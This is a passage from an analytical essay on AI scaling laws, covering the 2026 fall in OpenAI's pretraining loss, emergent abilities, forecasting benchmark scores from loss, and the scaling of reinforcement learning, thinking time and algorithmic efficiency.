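The slow line before 2026 also averages over uneven progress. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other, so the pace then was at least half that of 2026. After that, OpenAI's curve was nearly flat. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Anthropic's analysis of the data, gives losses of about 0.904 for GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, and about 0.902 for o3, a later reasoning model. GPT-4.5 was lower, at about 0.876. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-5.2's loss was still close to GPT-4's almost three years later, and that the new decline began with GPT-5.3. The near-identical losses suggest that several of these products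 were built on the same pretrained model, or very similar ones. If so, the 13 points represent fewer than 13 separate attempts to lower the loss.

So pretraining had not hit a wall, at least not one that lasted. Whether the loss fell as much as a scaling law would predict is harder to say, because the horizontal axis of the chart is time. To test the law, one would need the compute behind each model and an estimate of the floor, and OpenAI has published neither. The floor matters a great deal. Suppose that Hoffmann's constants, which give an exponent of 0.155 for the avoidable loss, also applied to OpenAI's code. A fall from 0.91 to 0.80 would then correspond to these increases in compute:

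| Assumed floor | Avoidable loss before and after | Increase in compute implied |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 → 0.30 | about 7.5 times |
| 0.7 | 0.21 → 0.10 | about 120 times |

Better algorithms could also supply part of the increase, so the same curve is compatible with a modest increase in scale, an enormous one, or a modest one combined with a lot of good research.

GPT-4.5 is the only model with even a rough public figure for the increase in compute. With the same exponent, ten times GPT-4's compute should have removed 30% of the avoidable loss. The loss fell by only about 0.034. If that was 30%, the whole avoidable loss was about 0.11 and the floor is near 0.80, but OpenAI's newer models are already below 0.8, so something in the calculation is wrong. GPT-4.5 may have used less than ten times the compute, the exponent for code may be smaller, or the run may have done worse than OpenAI's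 scaling law predicted. The reports of a "wall" could have been right about GPT-4.5 but wrong about pretraining in general.

### Why the fall sped up

The forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, considers delayed scaling the leading explanation. According to gw, it was widely understood that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as bringing together two years of research. METR's two lines meet at almost exactly that date. By gw's estimate, five or six months separate Spud from the pretraining run behind GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, so there was time to fix the problem, apply the accumulated research and then use the computing capacity added in the meantime.

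The other laboratory's record fits this fairly well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, gives the loss curve for Anthropic's models. (Jared Kaplan was the first author of the 2020 scaling paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.) Each company tests its models on its own code, so one can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly. METR thinks part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept declining before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Anthropic would then have had less to catch up on. But a delay at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster, even if the change was smaller.

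Better algorithms are part of gw's account, but the chart doesn't show training compute, so we can't tell how much of the fall they caused. Some people add that AI systems now speed up the research itself. This would be the most consequential explanation, because such a feedback loop might sustain the decline even after OpenAI had used up its backlog of stored gains. If the backlog were the cause, the decline would slow at that point. The only further data point so far is an unreleased internal model, which is not enough to tell the explanations apart. METR left it out of its fit, and according to thezvi, its loss is even lower than that of GPT-6.2.

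Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The test text is code, and developers have recently put much more emphasis on code in training, so a model could improve on this test without improving as much on anything else. Raschka mentions the proportion of code in the training mix as an example of unglamorous work that still yields gains. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. If OpenAI's models helped write any of the code in it, later models would predict that code more easily.

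There is some evidence against the worry about code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open-weight models on web pages, on code and on a miscellaneous mixture, using only text from after the models' training data ended. The three measures were strongly correlated, and Ivanov's results barely depended on which one was used. thezvi also doubts that the shape is an artefact. However, the models Ivanov tested come from companies other than OpenAI, which could settle the matter by publishing its own models' losses on ordinary prose.

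A change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, could distort the earlier part of the curve. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi relays a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so its tokens are longer on average and each is harder to predict. Suppose a file is 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model's loss is 0.91 per token, or 910 in total. If the new tokenizer needs only 900 tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well will have a loss of 1.01 per token. An uncorrected chart would therefore hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make that part of the curve look flatter than it should. This can't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

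Delayed scaling and stored-up research probably account for most of the bend at OpenAI. Neither explanation requires unusual assumptions, and the timing matches. The measurement problems more likely exaggerated the bend than created it.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of apparent cases of the abrupt changes that Kaplan and colleagues had warned about. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not have predicted it. In arithmetic with small whole numbers, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. On the MMLU exam questions, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing,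 but models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

If abilities appear this way, premise 2 is unreliable for planning, even if it is true. A company could lower the loss for years without any improvement on some task, or suddenly get an ability it had not prepared for.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Over 92% of the reported cases on BIG-bench involved one of two measures: exact match, which gives no credit unless the whole answer is right, or a multiple-choice grade. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and the model has the same loss on each, independently of the others. The probability of getting one token right is e^(−loss), and the probability of getting all ten right is e^(−10 × loss). In this table, every row halves the loss:

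| Loss per token | One token right | All ten tokens right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

The middle column rises steadily. In the last column, the model seems to have no ability in the first two rows and then gains it quickly. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits it got wrong, its improvement looked smooth. With larger test sets, they also found that the smaller models scored slightly above zero. They then deliberately produced "emergence" in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough measure. Wei and colleagues had seen a hint of this on several of their tasks, where the loss on the correct answer improved well before the score did.

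The reply is convincing about where many of the jumps came from, but it may not matter much to someone using the model. A commenter in *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, a forum discussion that shares the paper's title, objects that a smooth perplexity curve precisely measures the wrong thing. A smooth rise in a Go program's rating is informative because the rating measures winning, which is what people want. Nobody wants low perplexity for its own sake. In the table above, a customer will notice only the last column, because a ten-digit account number with nine correct digits is useless.

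Together, the two arguments suggest that ability can be forecast for tasks where someone has found an underlying measure that changes smoothly with scale and knows how it determines success. This is easy for arithmetic, but for a task like running a research project, it is not clear what would correspond to per-token loss or how many steps have to go right.

### Predicting benchmark scores from loss

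Researchers have tried to make such forecasts for ordinary benchmarks. The GPT-4 report included one for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the success rate on a subset of the problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The fit predicted GPT-4's performance well. As in the table, taking the logarithm matters because it turns a product of many small probabilities into a sum.

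In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta predicted its largest model's benchmark accuracy in two steps. It first used training compute to predict the model's loss on the correct answers, then converted that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to other models. On a set of school science questions, the prediction extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly too low. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models of different sizes on different amounts of the same data and found that those with equal loss did about equally well on benchmarks. On several hard benchmarks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below about 2.2, then improved. These results strongly support premise 2 under controlled conditions, with one laboratory, one kind of data and no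 training after pretraining.

Lower loss has been a less reliable sign of greater ability on individual tasks. Even the GPT-4 report gave a counterexample, a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Successively larger models had done worse on this task, so a forecaster extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to fail, but it got nearly every question right.

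In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing results for 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with lower loss on only 39% of them. On the others, scores jumped, fell, went up and down, or showed no trend distinguishable from noise. Small changes in the experiment, such as measuring loss on different text, could change the pattern, and sometimes changed which of two training datasets looked better.

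The result is less damaging than it sounds, partly because the models were small. They had at most about 7 billion parameters, and models of that size are close to guessing on many of the tasks. Gadre and colleagues, who originally trained the models, also found that the average error over a selection of tasks followed the loss closely. An average can be predictable even when results on individual tasks are not, because unexpectedly high and low results partly cancel. The average suits a claim about general ability quite well, but it is little help in predicting whether the next model can do a particular job.

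One source of the noise is that loss on the right answer does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among wrong answers. For example, on a question where the correct option is B, a small model might give B a probability of 0.2 and C 0.1, with the rest spread thinly over other tokens, so it picks B. A larger model might give B 0.3 and C 0.4. Its loss on the correct answer is lower, at 1.20 instead of 1.61, but it picks C. Forecasting the score therefore also requires predicting the probability of each plausible wrong answer.

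Small models almost never succeed at writing a proof or a program, where there are no options to choose from, so their scores give little to extrapolate from. *Pretraining Scaling Laws* (2025) uses pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a pass-at-100 of about 63%, so a larger k makes weak abilities measurable. The paper compares three ways to forecast the most expensive model's score from cheaper ones: by compute, by parameters and tokens, or by the probability that the model assigns to a reference solution. The last method uses loss, measured on solutions to the problems being tested instead of on general text.

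### Equal loss, unequal ability

All these methods work best when the models differ only in pretraining. Products also differ in other ways, especially in how much reinforcement learning they received. Kaplan's comparisons from December 2026, as oaoage reports them, show how much this matters. They use scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
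|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for the three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for the three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for the three | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

(The losses of the OpenAI models are on OpenAI's code and those of the Claude models on Anthropic's.)

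Epoch AI designed the ECI to compare models even when they were tested on different benchmarks. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty from all the scores, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

o3 scored 22 points higher on the index than GPT-4o at practically the same loss. Kaplan concludes that loss misses much of what makes models capable. But neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 was trained to reason at length, and GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower and scored 10 points higher. Nine months of progress in later training surely contributed to that difference, so the lower loss doesn't account for all 10 points. Still, the result is what we would expect if premise 2 is true. The premise fails only if it means that a model with lower loss must be more capable than any model with higher loss, because o3 had a higher loss than GPT-4.5 and scored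 12 points higher.

Improvements in loss and ability also sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that improvement on the ECI accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the forum writer nostalgebraist estimates that the rate roughly doubled and attributes the increase to OpenAI, whose models began improving faster in mid or late 2024. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. Anthropic's models accelerated similarly in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was making the same change to large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had made a year earlier.

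In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss fell several times faster than before, but METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own capability index. Epoch AI's published scores allow a rough check. GPT-5.2 scored 152 in December 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That is a rise of about 19 points a year, compared with Epoch's usual figure of 16.6 for the frontier since reasoning models arrived. The GPT-5.2 score is uncertain by several points in either direction. If ability followed loss closely, a sevenfold acceleration in the fall of loss should have been much more visible in the scores.

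Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December 2026, in a research note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. As Techkoll summarises it, models differ in the quality of the pretrained model and in how well they use additional output tokens, the text that a model writes while working on a problem. A model that uses a long chain of reasoning better will score higher on benchmarks even if its loss has barely changed. Both capability indices let models use output tokens flexibly. On this account, OpenAI's progress came mostly from longer and better reasoning in 2024 and 2025, and pretraining contributed more in 2026, so overall capability could rise steadily while the sources of improvement changed.

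If that is right, tests that leave less room for long attempts should show less of the earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* is consistent with this. It reports that progress sped up on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests a slightly different explanation, that reinforcement learning had not concentrated on problems of this kind. A better test would fix the number of output tokens and compare OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2. If long attempts explain the earlier acceleration, this test should show little progress up to GPT-5.2 and then a sharp break. The indices may also be missing a real break in ability, because benchmarks on which the newest models score near the maximum cannot register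 much further improvement.

A single index hides some of the variation between skills. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score and a record 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic, which scored 167.

Ivanov gives the most direct estimate of how much of the improvement in ability accompanied lower loss. The 19 models were all trained to reason and released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear formula using only the pretrained model's loss and the release date explained 90% of the variation in their ECI scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best models with published weights improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of the improvement (52%) would have happened with no reduction in loss, and the rest accompanied lower loss. The 52% share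 changed little when Ivanov varied the method in simple ways, but its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 35% to 75%.

Lower loss may not have caused all of the gain in ability that went along with it, because a developer that can afford more pretraining can usually also afford more reinforcement learning and better staff. Ivanov also doubts that the figure the formula gives necessarily applies to the leading closed models. In OpenAI's case, it clearly varied from year to year.

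The size of this share also matters for a proposed policy. Pachocki suggested that developers agree to limit how low the loss may go until they can understand and monitor AI systems well enough. Ivanov estimates that such a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but warn that companies could evade the limit, since a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but might still be extremely capable. Kaplan objects that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

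### What this does to premise 2

Models with lower loss are more capable on average, if their later training is similar. A developer planning a larger pretraining run has good reason to expect a more capable model, but still has to learn mostly from experience how much more capable it will be and at which tasks.

Extending the scaling law to AGI is harder, because the same loss can correspond to different levels of ability, so the law alone cannot give the compute required. A loss of about 0.90 on OpenAI's code corresponded to a score of 127 with the training that GPT-4o received and 149 with o3's. The loss needed for AGI must therefore depend on the later training, and if Ivanov's trend continues, developers will need less pretraining each year to reach any given score. The required loss might be far below today's, or some laboratory might already have reached it without yet knowing how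 to train the rest of the system.

OpenAI's models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025 while their loss hardly changed, so a rise in ability does not show that pretraining compute was used well. The scaling-law equations of 2020 and 2022 have no term for reinforcement learning or long reasoning. Anyone who cites this improvement in favour of larger computing clusters therefore has to show that those methods also keep producing gains as compute grows.

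## Scaling reinforcement learning and thinking time

OpenAI's models improved from GPT-4o to o3 without much change in pretraining loss, largely because the company used far more compute for reinforcement learning (RL) and had the models generate much more text before each answer. Researchers call the second method inference scaling, or test-time scaling. Both methods have produced smooth curves that look like scaling laws, but researchers have tested them over much shorter ranges than the pretraining laws.

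### Ways to spend more on an answer

A model has to process more tokens to use more compute on a problem. It can write one long chain of thought, working through intermediate steps, checking them and trying another approach if the first fails. It can also draft an answer and revise it several times.

Alternatively, the model can make many separate attempts, and a program then picks an answer. The program may take a majority vote or use a verifier, a second model trained to score answers. In a search, the verifier scores unfinished solutions step by step, and the program extends the promising ones and drops the rest.

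Picking the right attempt can be harder than producing it. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, a majority vote will find it when the mistakes are scattered, but if the model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more votes make that answer more likely to win. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced its first reasoning model, o1, reports results from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. A version of o1 wrote many candidate programs for each problem, and the rules allowed it to submit 50. It scored 213 points when OpenAI's software chose the 50, and would have averaged 156 with a random choice. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

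### The o1 curves

The announcement became famous for two charts that plotted o1's accuracy on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, against the compute used in RL and the compute used in answering. In both, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts.

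In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord reads the slopes off these charts. o1's accuracy rose from about 20% to about 80% with a hundred times as much thinking, or about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Ord finds similar slopes for Anthropic's first reasoning model and for several OpenAI models on a set of visual puzzles, though some other combinations of model and test level off below 80%. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that a straight line on such a chart means equal gains in accuracy require exponentially growing amounts of compute.

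The line also can't go on for long. At 30 points per tenfold increase, a model at 80% would reach 100% with less than five times the compute. Ord presumes that the straight part is the middle of an S-shaped curve. A harder test would start a new curve lower down, but the old curve doesn't show how steep the new one will be.

### When more thinking beats a larger model

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked whether a developer should use a larger model or give a smaller one more thinking time. They took a version of Google's PaLM 2, trained it further to revise its answers or to score steps, and tested it on 500 high-school competition problems. To measure difficulty, they had the model attempt each problem 2,048 times and sorted the problems into five groups by success rate.

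The best method depended on the group. Revision tended to help on easier problems, where the first draft was usually close. Harder problems more often needed several different approaches, so parallel attempts or search did better. Choosing the method by difficulty matched the accuracy of simply taking the best of many attempts with about a quarter of the compute. (This doesn't count the compute needed to find out how difficult a problem is.)

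They then compared the small model with one about 14 times larger that answered only once, giving both the same total compute. Suppose the small model has N parameters, trains on X tokens and would generate Y tokens over its lifetime. It costs 6NX to train and 2NY to run, and the larger model costs 14 times as much on both counts. If the developer keeps the small model and spends the whole difference on thinking, it can generate k times as many tokens, where

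$$k = 14 + 39\,\frac{X}{Y}$$

| Lifetime use compared with training text | Extra thinking the small model can afford |
|---|---|
| One-tenth as many tokens | 404 times |
| The same number | 53 times |
| Ten times as many | 18 times |

When use was light, the small model usually did better, sometimes even on hard questions, but with heavy use it did better only on the easier ones. On the hardest questions, extra thinking barely helped, and pretraining a larger model was the better use of compute. This makes sense, because a model that succeeds once in ten thousand attempts has only about a 0.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 53 attempts.

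*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on 500 competition problems by using the best method for applying extra compute. But the best method again varied with the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. These experiments show that thinking can replace a lot of pretraining when a small model can sometimes solve the problem already. They don't show forecasters how much pretraining it would replace in other kinds of work.

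### A scaling law with a ceiling

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) is a more systematic study of RL scaling. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 processors. Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 maths problems. For each problem the model wrote 16 solutions, and a program checked the final answers. The researchers held back 1,000 problems and measured the model's success rate on them every 100 training steps.

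They fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

R is the success rate after RL compute C, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the maximum success rate that R approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

To see why the ceiling matters for a forecast, take a made-up model that starts at 25% and has a ceiling of 65%, with B equal to 1. A forecaster sees the first three results and has to choose between the S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic axis:

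| RL compute, in multiples of C_mid | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29% | 29% |
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 61% | 61% |
| 100 | 65% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 94% |

A straight line and an S-curve both fit the first three results perfectly. Someone who trusts the straight line will pay for a hundred times more RL and expect a gain of 33 points, but will gain only 4 if the S-curve is right.

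Khatri and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours and tried to predict the second half of the run from the first. A power law fitted to the results from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours predicted an eventual success rate of 100%. When they left out the results before 5,000 GPU-hours, the prediction fell to 74%. The S-curve predicted 64.5% with or without those early results, and the actual success rate levelled off near 65%.

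The irreducible loss in the pretraining laws depends on the text, whereas the ceiling in the RL law depends on the model and training method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer answers and larger batches of problems also raised it, but they slowed progress at first, so a developer who judged by short runs would have rejected them. A larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. A flattening curve is therefore a reason to change the model or training method, and doesn't show that RL in general can produce no further gains.

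The law is still much less well established than the one for pretraining. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss by extrapolating over a factor of at least 10,000 in compute, but Khatri and colleagues extrapolated over a factor of two in their largest run and just under three with a larger model. They also tested mainly on problems similar to those in training, and some of the methods they compared became unstable before the curve was much use.

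Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two curves using a model with 14 billion parameters. Both curves fitted almost equally well over the first 200 training steps. When the researchers extended training to nearly twice the compute, a model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on maths and code flattened out as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for maths and for the average score, but less so for coding and planning. Cheng and colleagues also mention that Meta reported straight-line gains for its Muse Spark model in April 2026, as one would expect from a run that hasn't come near its ceiling.

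Some RL research outside language models has extrapolated further. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that Elo rating, a relative measure of skill best known from chess, rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and that this trend reliably forecast results at up to a hundred times more compute. Part of the difference may come from the choice of measure, since a success rate cannot exceed 100% but an Elo rating has no maximum.

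### Ord's estimates

Ord's main concern is how much compute RL requires. On the o1 charts, the line for RL is half as steep as the line for thinking. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase. OpenAI's chart for o3 is roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. As a rule of thumb, ten times as much RL gives the same gain as three times as much thinking.

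Ord then compares this with pretraining. Two earlier analyses, one based on board games, suggest that a model needs about 1,000 times as much thinking to match a hundredfold increase in training compute, roughly the step between generations of GPT. For the same gain, RL compute has to grow by twice as many factors of ten as thinking, so matching that step would take 1,000,000 times as much RL compute.

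RL could nevertheless be scaled up with little extra compute at first because it started from almost nothing. If o1's RL used 1% as much compute as its pretraining and o3's used 10%, total training compute rose only from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pretraining. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. In late 2025 Ord thought that xAI's Grok 4 had reached that point and that other companies were close, so easy RL scaling might end after another 10-fold or 100-fold increase.

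It is hard to check how much compute labs use for RL relative to pretraining. Epoch AI puts Grok 4's RL somewhere between 10% and 100% of its pretraining compute. Estimates vary even for DeepSeek, which published much more than its rivals. Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% for R1-Zero, measured in GPU-hours, while Epoch AI's figures for the closely related R1, measured in operations, come to almost 19%.

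In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord had offered a reason for the poor returns. In pretraining, the model learns at most 16 bits from each token early on and a few bits later. In RL, the model may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether the answer was right, which is one bit at most.

A commenter in *How well does RL scale*, a forum discussion of Ord's essay, pointed out that this doesn't explain the slope, because if RL were always 10,000 times less efficient, its line would shift to the right but stay just as steep. For the line to be shallower, efficiency has to fall as training goes on, and longer answers could cause that. If answers lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps, as they roughly did for R1, compute grows as the square of the number of steps, so a hundred times the compute allows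 only ten times as many steps. If ability rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, the line will then be half as steep. Ord accepted that this might be a large part of the explanation.

The commenter guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many factors of ten as pretraining, not three times as many. A step between GPT generations would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL compute, instead of 1,000,000 times as much. That range seems more plausible than Ord's figure, which is the product of two rough ratios, one of them taken mostly from a single company's charts of a single exam. The step would still be very expensive for a company that already spends as much on RL as on pretraining.

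Another commenter objected that RL and thinking are not interchangeable, because RL raises the level at which further thinking stops helping. The evidence is mixed. Cheng and colleagues gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. After RL, the models solved more maths problems on the first attempt, but usually solved fewer within 1,024 attempts than they had before it. In those cases, RL had mostly raised the probability of solutions the model could already find, and had lost some rare ones. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the original model hardly ever solved, RL raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. So RL sometimes extends what a model can do, and sometimes only reduces the number of attempts it needs.

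Ord also assumed that pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's loss fell in 2026, so that assumption is out of date. Ord's estimate of RL's slope may still be right, since the leading companies don't publish their RL compute.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's capability index, the ECI, is the main evidence that these methods changed the overall pace of progress. Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, kept the 17 that set a new record, and fitted two connected straight lines to their scores. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The ratio between the two rates is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1. Two lines fit better than one in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the criterion. Growth in METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete also sped up, by 40% from October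 2024.

Epoch AI and nostalgebraist both connect the change with reasoning models and RL, but the dates don't fit perfectly. OpenAI released the first version of o1 on 12 September 2024, after the 19 August end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the change.

Judging from the individual scores, the early date seems to have two causes. Progress was unusually slow in the year before the break. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo, the record holder 13 months later, scored 127.3. Several models that did not reason at length then made up some ground, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 in June 2024, so part of the acceleration was a recovery from the slow year.

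Reasoning models still made a large difference. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.3, about 8 points above the best model without long reasoning, which equals a year's progress at the old rate. The gains continued, and the record rose by almost 12 points over the next 11 months, to 154 for Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI did not test its two lines against a smooth exponential curve, which would need no special cause in 2024. Such a curve would be hard to rule out with 17 records.

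RL and longer thinking probably caused most of the faster progress after September 2024, but the ECI can't separate their effects, because the same models used both. Ord's comparison of two Anthropic models, one of them probably built on the other, suggests that longer thinking mattered more than RL at first. When both models gave equally long answers, the reasoning model was only a little better. Most of its advantage came from using about 30 times as many tokens.

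### Paying once or paying for every answer

A developer pays for RL once, but pays for longer thinking every time someone uses the model. Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times the RL improves a model as much as three times the thinking. If an answer costs one cent and customers ask for a billion answers a day, tripling the thinking raises the cost to three cents an answer, which adds $20 million a day.

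| RL compute as a share of pretraining | One-off cost of the increase | Days until longer thinking would have cost more |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | $90 million | 4.5 |
| From 10% to 100% | $900 million | 45 |
| From 100% to 1,000% | $9 billion | 450 |

The first two increases in RL are clearly worth it for this developer, but the third may not pay for itself before the model is obsolete. For a specialist service with a million answers a day, longer thinking costs only $20,000 more a day, and even the first increase in RL would take over 12 years to pay for itself.

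The choice between more training and longer thinking also changes who needs the hardware and when. For training, the developer needs a large group of closely connected chips for some months before release. For longer thinking, whoever runs the model needs chips after release, in proportion to the number of users, for as long as they keep using it. Those chips can be in many places, because one customer's question rarely depends on another's. If the developer publishes the weights, its customers may have to find the hardware themselves. RL falls in between, since most of its work is generating answers. In a typical run by Khatri and colleagues, 64 of the 80 processors wrote solutions and 16 updated the model.

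Demand for this hardware depends on what people will pay per answer. A company can recover the cost of training by finding more customers, but each new customer adds to the cost of thinking time. Ord notes that many consumers pay about a dollar a day and guesses that most would not pay much more than ten. If so, companies could not spend 1,000 times as much on each answer until tokens became far cheaper. A commenter replied that models with more RL can do longer and more valuable tasks, for which people will pay more. Both can be right, since a household won't pay $1,000 a day for better answers to the same questions, but a company might if the model did work that would otherwise cost it more.

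### Dividing one budget

A developer must divide its compute among pretraining, RL and thinking, and each affects the returns from the others. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured part of this interaction using chess, where a program can check every move and small models take little compute to train. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then trained them with RL on chess puzzles, testing 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

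The pretraining loss predicted how well a model would do after a given amount of RL. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL. As the total budget grew, the best share for RL grew too, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. In a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, longer pretraining also led to better results from RL and faster improvement.

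Lower pretraining loss still helps when most of the visible progress comes from RL, and a company that neglects pretraining will get less from RL and thinking time. But in the chess experiments, the best way to divide compute between pretraining and RL depended on the goal. When the models had 16 attempts at each puzzle instead of one, RL helped the larger models very little, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

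No single scaling law can therefore predict a model's ability from its total compute. A forecaster also needs to know how the developer divides the compute, which RL method it uses, how long the model is allowed to think and what kind of task it faces. Shen and colleagues could control all these factors for chess puzzles. Outsiders know the prices and benchmark scores of the leading commercial models, but rarely how much compute went into RL.

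## Doing more with the same compute

Two developers with the same chips can train very different models if one has better training methods. Researchers call improvements in these methods algorithmic progress, and usually measure it by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same loss. If a training run uses 10²⁵ operations and its methods are four times as efficient as those of a reference year, its effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

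Suppose the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every eight months. After two years it has halved three times, so a cluster that hasn't grown can match what eight times as many chips would have achieved with the old methods. With Hoffmann's exponent of 0.155, this eightfold gain removes 28% of the avoidable loss. A competitor that uses the same methods and also quadruples its compute every year will have 128 times the effective compute it started with, and will remove 53%.

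According to premise 4, gains in efficiency do not remove the need for more compute. This is easy to defend for companies in a race, where the one with more chips stays ahead, but harder if AGI is a fixed level of ability that someone merely wants to reach. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months for ten years, the effective compute of a fixed cluster would grow by a factor of about 33,000. A patient developer could then wait instead of building more, but only if efficiency kept improving after compute stopped growing.

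### Estimating the rate

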